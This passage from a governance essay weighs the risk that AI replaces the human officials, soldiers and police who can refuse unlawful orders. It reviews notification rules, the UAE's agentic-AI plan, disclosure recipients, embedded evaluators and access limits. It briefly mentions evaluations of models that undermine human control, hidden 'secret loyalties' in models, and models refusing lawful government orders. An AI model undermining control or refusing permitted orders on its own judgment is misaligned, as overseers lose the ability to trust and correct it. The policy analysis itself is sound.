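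Under this rule, a force would need the agreement of 100 officers to use 5,000 armed drones at once. The rule responds to Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button". Longview Philanthropy similarly warns that a shrinking number of people in control would create single points of failure, which an enemy or a disloyal insider could exploit. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, mainly because of operational risks.

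The rule does not depend on a definition of autonomy, which is useful because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). An inspector would count machines and officers, whether or not the machines chose their own targets. Legislators would probably have to exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles, as the Pentagon's directive does, because there is no time to consult several officers.

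A commander could still get around the rule by choosing 100 loyal officers or collecting their passwords. The rule could also fail if the software that connects the drones picks the targets for all 100 groups, because each officer would then see only a small part of the operation and might have no way of knowing that it is unlawful. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The rule would work better if every officer had to see the purpose of the whole operation before authorising a group.

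> **Illustration 2: decisions about people.** A public body must give notice at least 90 days before AI takes over decisions to detain people, fine them, or cut off their benefits, licences, bank accounts, electricity or telephone service. AI has taken over if no official decides each case, or if officials have less than half the time per case that they had when this rule took effect. The notice must say how many officials decide cases now, how many will remain, and who can suspend the system.

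The condition about time is meant to catch officials who approve whatever the AI recommends. Suppose an agency has 60 officials who decide 40,000 fines a year, and it plans to keep only four officials for the same work. If each works 220 days a year, seven and a half hours a day, the time available for each fine falls from about two and a half hours to ten minutes. The agency would have to give notice even though a human would still approve every fine.

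The rule has to compare each year with a fixed date. If it compared each year only with the one before, an agency could cut the time per case by 40 percent every year and never have to report. After three years, its officials would have about a fifth of the original time for each case.

The main objection to this rule is that it could produce too many notices. It could cover speed cameras, for example, which have issued fines with little human involvement for years and which few people consider a step towards dictatorship. Legislators could exempt small fines that follow automatically from a measurement, but a government could then harass an opponent with hundreds of them. To prevent this, legislators could limit the exemption to fines that total less than a certain amount per person each year. Agencies will also want an exception for emergencies. This exception should be short, because rulers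 are most likely to misuse these powers during an emergency.

### Testing the triggers on the United Arab Emirates

The Emirati government has announced the largest handover of this kind so far. It wants to move 50 percent of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Ministers and directors general will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards.

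The announcement does not mean that half of the officials will lose their jobs. It contains no figure for posts, and the government says it wants to involve all federal employees in the change. The Dubai Media Office later described a programme to train 80,000 of them. It also says the first four agents handle procurement, tax auditing, customer satisfaction and technical support.

None of the American or European rules applies to the Emirati government, but one can ask what would happen if it had adopted them.

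| Trigger | Would the plan set it off? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 and the reports to Congress | No, because the announced services involve no weapons |
| AB 481 | No, unless the overseeing body had added the software to its list |
| AI inventories | Yes, for civilian agencies |
| Job-loss bill | Only if agencies laid people off or left posts empty because of AI |
| EU register | In part: yes for decisions about benefits, probably not for tax auditing |
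| Illustration 1 | No, for the same reason as Directive 3000.09 |
| Illustration 2 | Yes, for any agent that takes over decisions to fine people or cut them off |

A government that wants to ruin a critic can start with a tax audit, but under the EU Act's recitals, systems that tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk police systems. An inventory would list the auditing agent but not the number of auditors remaining. Under the second illustration, the tax authority would not have to give notice if the agent only suggests which companies to examine and auditors keep enough time to decide. If the agent imposes penalties itself, the authority would have to report before it started.

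The Emirati plan is an easy case for a use trigger because the government announced it proudly. The notice would mainly add facts that the announcement leaves out, such as which decisions officials will stop making and who can switch an agent off. A 90-day wait would slow down ministers who are assessed on speed, giving them a strong reason to describe each new agent as an assistant.

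## Who should receive the results, and what should they do with them?

A developer whose model can replace human enforcers should tell several bodies at once, including some that neither the government nor its own executives control. Most reports about dangerous AI go to the government or to company executives. The European AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office all belong to the executive branch, and under a safety framework, test results go to the company's leaders. That works for biological weapons because ministers and executives almost never want a pandemic, but a minister or an executive may well want to do without human enforcers.

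Developers usually respond to a dangerous capability by restricting access to the model, but that is also risky here because it could leave the model with the few people best placed to seize power.

### Comparing the recipients

A recipient should understand the results, have the power to respond, keep the sensitive parts secret, and be independent of anyone who might misuse the model. No candidate fully meets all four criteria. The ratings below are rough judgements for a democracy whose institutions still work.

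| Recipient | Independence | Technical competence | Power to act | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Low if executives are the danger, fair if a government is | Fair | High inside the company | High |
| Company staff | Fair, though their jobs depend on the company | High | Can refuse to work or raise the alarm | Fair |
| Executive agencies and AI safety institutes | Low if the government is the danger | High in the best institutes | High | High |
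| Legislators of all main parties | High for the opposition | Low without expert help | High for a majority, but slow | Fair |
| Courts and inspectors general | High for courts, fair for inspectors | Low to fair | Courts can stop a ministry; inspectors can investigate it | High |
| Independent auditors | Fair if the company chooses them | High | Can only report | High |
| Other governments | High, but they have their own interests | Varies | Low, apart from diplomacy and trade | Fair |
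| The public | High | Low, apart from outside researchers | Votes, protests and strikes | None |

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have the best combination of skill and security. But they usually answer to a minister, who could order them to keep a result secret.

A company relies on its staff to carry out its decisions, as a state relies on soldiers, police and officials. Engineers who learn that their model could run a secret police office can refuse to deliver it, but only while the company still needs them. Forethought therefore recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could do their jobs.

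A judge can order a ministry to stop, but generally only after someone brings a case. Inspectors general, who investigate US federal agencies from the inside, can open an inquiry themselves. But they belong to the executive branch, so a president may try to remove them. Longview Philanthropy offered to fund research and training to support inspectors general and legislative oversight committees. It also invited proposals for tools, including AI, that would help legislators and judges follow what defence and intelligence agencies do.

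In a federal country, reports can go to state governments as well as the national executive. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general did not need the White House's agreement to sue. A state government could misuse AI too, but a president would find it harder to suppress a report that the states had also received.

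### Forethought's list

Forethought would ideally like developers to publish all the information it wants from them, but it accepts that national security, the risk of misuse and trade secrets will sometimes prevent this. In those cases, developers should still inform a significant number of their own employees, executive branch officials, legislators and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The legislators should include several people from every major party. Where possible, developers should also tell academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists.

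The list is long mainly so that more people can notice a danger and intervene. The recipients also make up for each other's weaknesses. A legislator may not be able to tell whether a staffing trial was fair, but can rely on auditors who have checked it. Employees may know what the company left out. Opposition legislators have a motive to ask awkward questions, and members of the governing party usually have the votes to act on the answers.

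Forethought doesn't think information is enough without the power to act on it. It also wants strong, independent company boards, contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects, and possibly laws requiring approval for certain developments. Its list of recipients leaves out courts and inspectors general, although it would have courts help oversee any single national AI project. Including them would be useful, since a ruler may control both the executive and a majority of legislators.

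### One report, two routes

Suppose a staffing trial shows, as in the earlier illustration, that detaining 300 activists a month takes 400 people today and would take 69 with a new model. The developer writes a report with the total, the number of people in each role, and a description of the software.

*A single executive agency.* Suppose the developer reports only to the national AI agency, whose experts confirm the result within two weeks, and the director tells the minister responsible. The minister might ask the legislature for new safeguards, but one acting in bad faith could classify the report, ask the developer for a private demonstration and order the system, all without breaking the reporting law. Opposition legislators might first hear of it when the analysts' posts disappeared from the next budget. Even an honest agency could file the report and forget it, because nobody outside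 would know to ask.

This time the developer sends the report to several bodies on the same day: the agency, a legislator from the governing party, one from the opposition, an independent auditor and an allied country's AI safety institute. The minister can no longer suppress it alone. But the opposition legislator might leak the staffing table to embarrass the government, and the ally might copy the method for its own police. Each recipient might also assume that another will act. If the auditor doubts the figure of 69, the minister can cite the disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

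Adding recipients makes both an alarm and a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 40 percent chance of raising the alarm when it should and a 5 percent chance of leaking the table. If they act independently, going from one recipient to five increases the chance of at least one alarm from 40 to 92 percent and the chance of a leak from 5 to 23 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a minister could put pressure on several of them at once.

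Sending a recipe for a biological weapon to several bodies might make the risk of a leak too great. But the person best able to use a staffing table is a ruler with a police force, and he may already have it if the report went only to his agency. This is a strong argument for sending the table to several bodies.

If the agency received the report a month before the other recipients, it could classify the contents before they had read them. A law could require the agency to say publicly within, for example, 60 days what it had done about the report, so that the other recipients would know how long to wait for it.

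### Does a report advertise the capability?

A true report can be dangerous if the wrong people learn from it what is possible. Researchers call this an *information hazard*. For example, a ruler who had never considered automating his detention office might get the idea from an announcement that a model had crossed the threshold.

But the idea itself is hardly secret. Governments already announce plans to replace officials with AI, and developers advertise their models as able to do office work. A ruler can ask a supplier for a demonstration, so secrecy would mostly keep his opponents ignorant. The objection is much stronger for the staffing details and the software.

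A developer could therefore release information in stages. It might give the full report to the selected recipients immediately, announce within 30 days that a model had crossed the threshold, and publish the numbers for each role after six months. It would keep the software and instructions confidential. Security researchers similarly tell a company about a flaw in its software and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish the details. But no software fix can stop a ministry from dismissing its staff, so the developer should set the publication dates in advance. If it waited until the problem was solved, it might never publish.

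OpenAI has shown that a company can announce a dangerous capability quickly without explaining how to use it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. It made the announcement before its tests had finished, describing the threshold and its new precautions but giving no attack methods.

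The best recent test of redacted disclosure is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

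Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is the information-hazard objection, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make it, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

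Even with these redactions, METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

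A report on human enforcers might need fewer redactions than this one, since nobody could learn how to run the office from the number 69. But someone has to decide what to remove, and if the government decided alone, it could remove the number.

### Whistleblowers

For cases in which developers hide or distort what they should disclose, Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

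At the start of 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for employees to report breaches of its safety framework. Employees can now also ask informally whether something might be a breach. But an employee who reported that executives had hidden a staffing trial might be told that no breach had occurred, because the framework has no threshold for AI replacing human enforcers. California's new whistleblower protections offer little more help, because they cover only a narrow set of dangers.

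A company's internal channel or an agency's hotline is also of little use when the problem is the company's leaders or the minister. Employees need a lawful way to report to someone else, such as a legislative committee with members from several parties, especially when they work on secret government contracts, where going to a journalist may be a crime.

Automation weakens this safeguard. The office that shrinks from 400 people to 69 loses 331 potential whistleblowers, including the clerks and analysts most likely to have read the files.

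Forethought suggests that AI could partly replace them. Developers could configure their systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Longview invited designs for government AI that could report illegal requests. But an AI system that processes one file at a time may not have enough information to recognise a crime, and false alarms could make people ignore real ones. Whoever controls the system could also change where the alerts go, so a ruler could have it report on his officials to him.

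### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such access could reveal much more than a test of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator working inside the company might learn that executives had stopped asking their staff for help, which no test of the model could show.

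| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
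| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff; no internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can make narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. METR, an outside evaluator, may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms followed difficult negotiations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control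 over what evaluators could publish. Some other evaluators have much narrower access to Anthropic and need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, which includes METR, Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo Research, has disappointed some researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

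One of OpenAI's conditions would make the programme a weak channel for whistleblowers. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

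Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

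METR's findings still have some value despite these serious objections. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem that companies choose their own evaluators. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

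The companies still decide what a finding means for them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own view in the coming weeks. An evaluator can make such a disagreement public but cannot force the company to act.

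On the replacement of human enforcers, the evaluators' most useful role would be to receive the results of a staffing trial. METR could check the result at Anthropic and publish its conclusion even if executives or ministers wanted to keep it secret. It would be much less able to detect what happened after a sale, because it cannot see customer data and so might not know that a ministry was using the model. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether models misbehave and whether the company's safeguards would catch them, so the assessors might have nothing to report if an obedient model helped a minister replace his staff.

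### Restricting access or sharing it

Restricting access to a model that has crossed the threshold reduces what Forethought calls proliferation risk, the risk that terrorists or hostile states get a dangerous capability. But Forethought warns that restricting access can also increase the risk of a coup. That risk becomes very high if only one actor can use the capability, because nobody else can match or check that actor.

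Denying everyone access to the model avoids both dangers only if the safeguards work, because a single person who gets around them would have exclusive access. For dangerous capabilities, Forethought therefore prefers to give several trusted groups access and have more than one party monitor their use. Who belongs in those groups depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
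|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring; others later |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can create secret loyalties that others cannot detect |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments, among others |

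Forethought puts AI that can automate officials' work in the last of these groups, so it advises that a developer should normally release such a model to the public. Most safety frameworks do the opposite when a model reaches a threshold.

With public access to the model, an opposition party could plan its campaigns and a lawyer could check a thousand detention orders for a pattern. But a ruler who can replace his clerks no longer needs their consent, even if every citizen has the same model, so public access doesn't restore the protection that came from clerks being able to refuse orders. Sharing the model works better against a ruler's advantage over rivals, such as better strategy, than against his reduced dependence on other people.

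Equal access to the model may also not produce equal results. Forethought points out that the best results may require a lot of computing power. A ministry could run 10,000 copies of a model, while a local newspaper could afford three.

### Two restricted models

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 tested the case for limited sharing. The model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. It gave access only to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, who were to use the model to strengthen their defences. Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud division and JPMorgan Chase. Amodei later cited the model as proof that AI had become a tool of global and national strategic importance.

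This is close to what Forethought recommends for hacking. Defenders had time to repair their systems before attackers obtained similar models, and no single actor had the model to itself. But one company chose which defenders got access. A bank on the list could look for weaknesses in its own systems, while an election authority or opposition party that wasn't on the list would have had to rely on others to do so. Anthropic also had exclusive access for several weeks before the announcement.

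OpenAI restricted the advanced hacking functions of its Astra model instead of the whole model. In August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. After rating Astra Critical in September, OpenAI limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The version it began to release more widely refuses advanced hacking requests.

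For the public, this was a better compromise than withholding Astra completely, because people could still use it for research, writing and strategy. But OpenAI kept the unrestricted version and chose who else could use it. The limits therefore did little to reduce the risk that the company's own leaders might misuse the model. That risk would depend on OpenAI's internal controls. Customers also could not easily tell how large the gap was between the public and internal versions.

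Neither approach would work well for a model that can replace officials. OpenAI can try to block a recognisable set of hacking skills, but a developer cannot block ordinary office work without losing most of its customers. If the developer instead offered the unrestricted model only to trusted customers, as with Mythos Preview, governments would probably be among the first to get access.

### Other ways to respond

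A better response would leave the model widely available and limit how governments can use it to replace people. Different recipients control different parts of this response. A developer can change its contracts, a legislature can require a minimum number of human officials, and a court can enforce that requirement.

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one provider, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems does not affect all of them. The providers must also rely on different AI developers, or one compromised model could end up in all of their systems. This is a good defence against a hidden plot by a supplier, but it doesn't help if a minister gives an unlawful order and every provider's system obeys it.

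Under *split command*, no one person controls a large force, so a minister would have to persuade more people. Forethought suggests that bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and that autonomous weapons should have an off switch that works even if the AI does not understand the command.

Limiting how much one person can approve would apply the same principle to office work. In the detention example, the model reduces the number of supervisors from 30 to ten. If each supervisor could approve no more than ten detentions a month, the operation would still need 30. The total would rise from 69 to 89, back above the action level of 80. A ruler could fill the 20 extra posts with loyalists, but he would have to find them and keep them loyal.

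*Models that refuse unlawful orders* would replace some of the refusals lost when AI takes over from soldiers, police and officials. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, and training those used in government to obey only orders that fit their institution's official purpose. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an uprising.

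Deciding who should interpret these rules is difficult. If a model follows whatever its authors intended, the authors have too much power, because they may be the only people who know what they intended. If the model defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. A model that relies only on the text may exploit a loophole that no one foresaw. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing models on a very large number of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

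Even an AI that obeyed the law perfectly would not be enough to stop a leader who takes power more slowly, by changing the law first. Longview asks what a model should do with an order that is legal under domestic law but would concentrate power or make later law-breaking possible. A human official might resign over such an order. A developer that trained its model to refuse such orders would be making a political judgement on behalf of an elected government, and voters might reasonably object.

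*Conditions in government contracts* avoid some of these problems because people can debate them openly before a sale. Once a system crosses a threshold, its developer could require a ministry to keep a certain number of officials, let an auditor see its records and notify the legislature before each new use. But after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, few suppliers may be willing to insist on such terms unless a law imposes them on all suppliers.

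Most of these measures have to be in place before the ministry starts dismissing people. It could switch off a faulty AI system in an afternoon, but replacing 331 experienced analysts, clerks and supervisors could take years. During that time, even a government that wanted to restore the old safeguards might have to keep using the AI.
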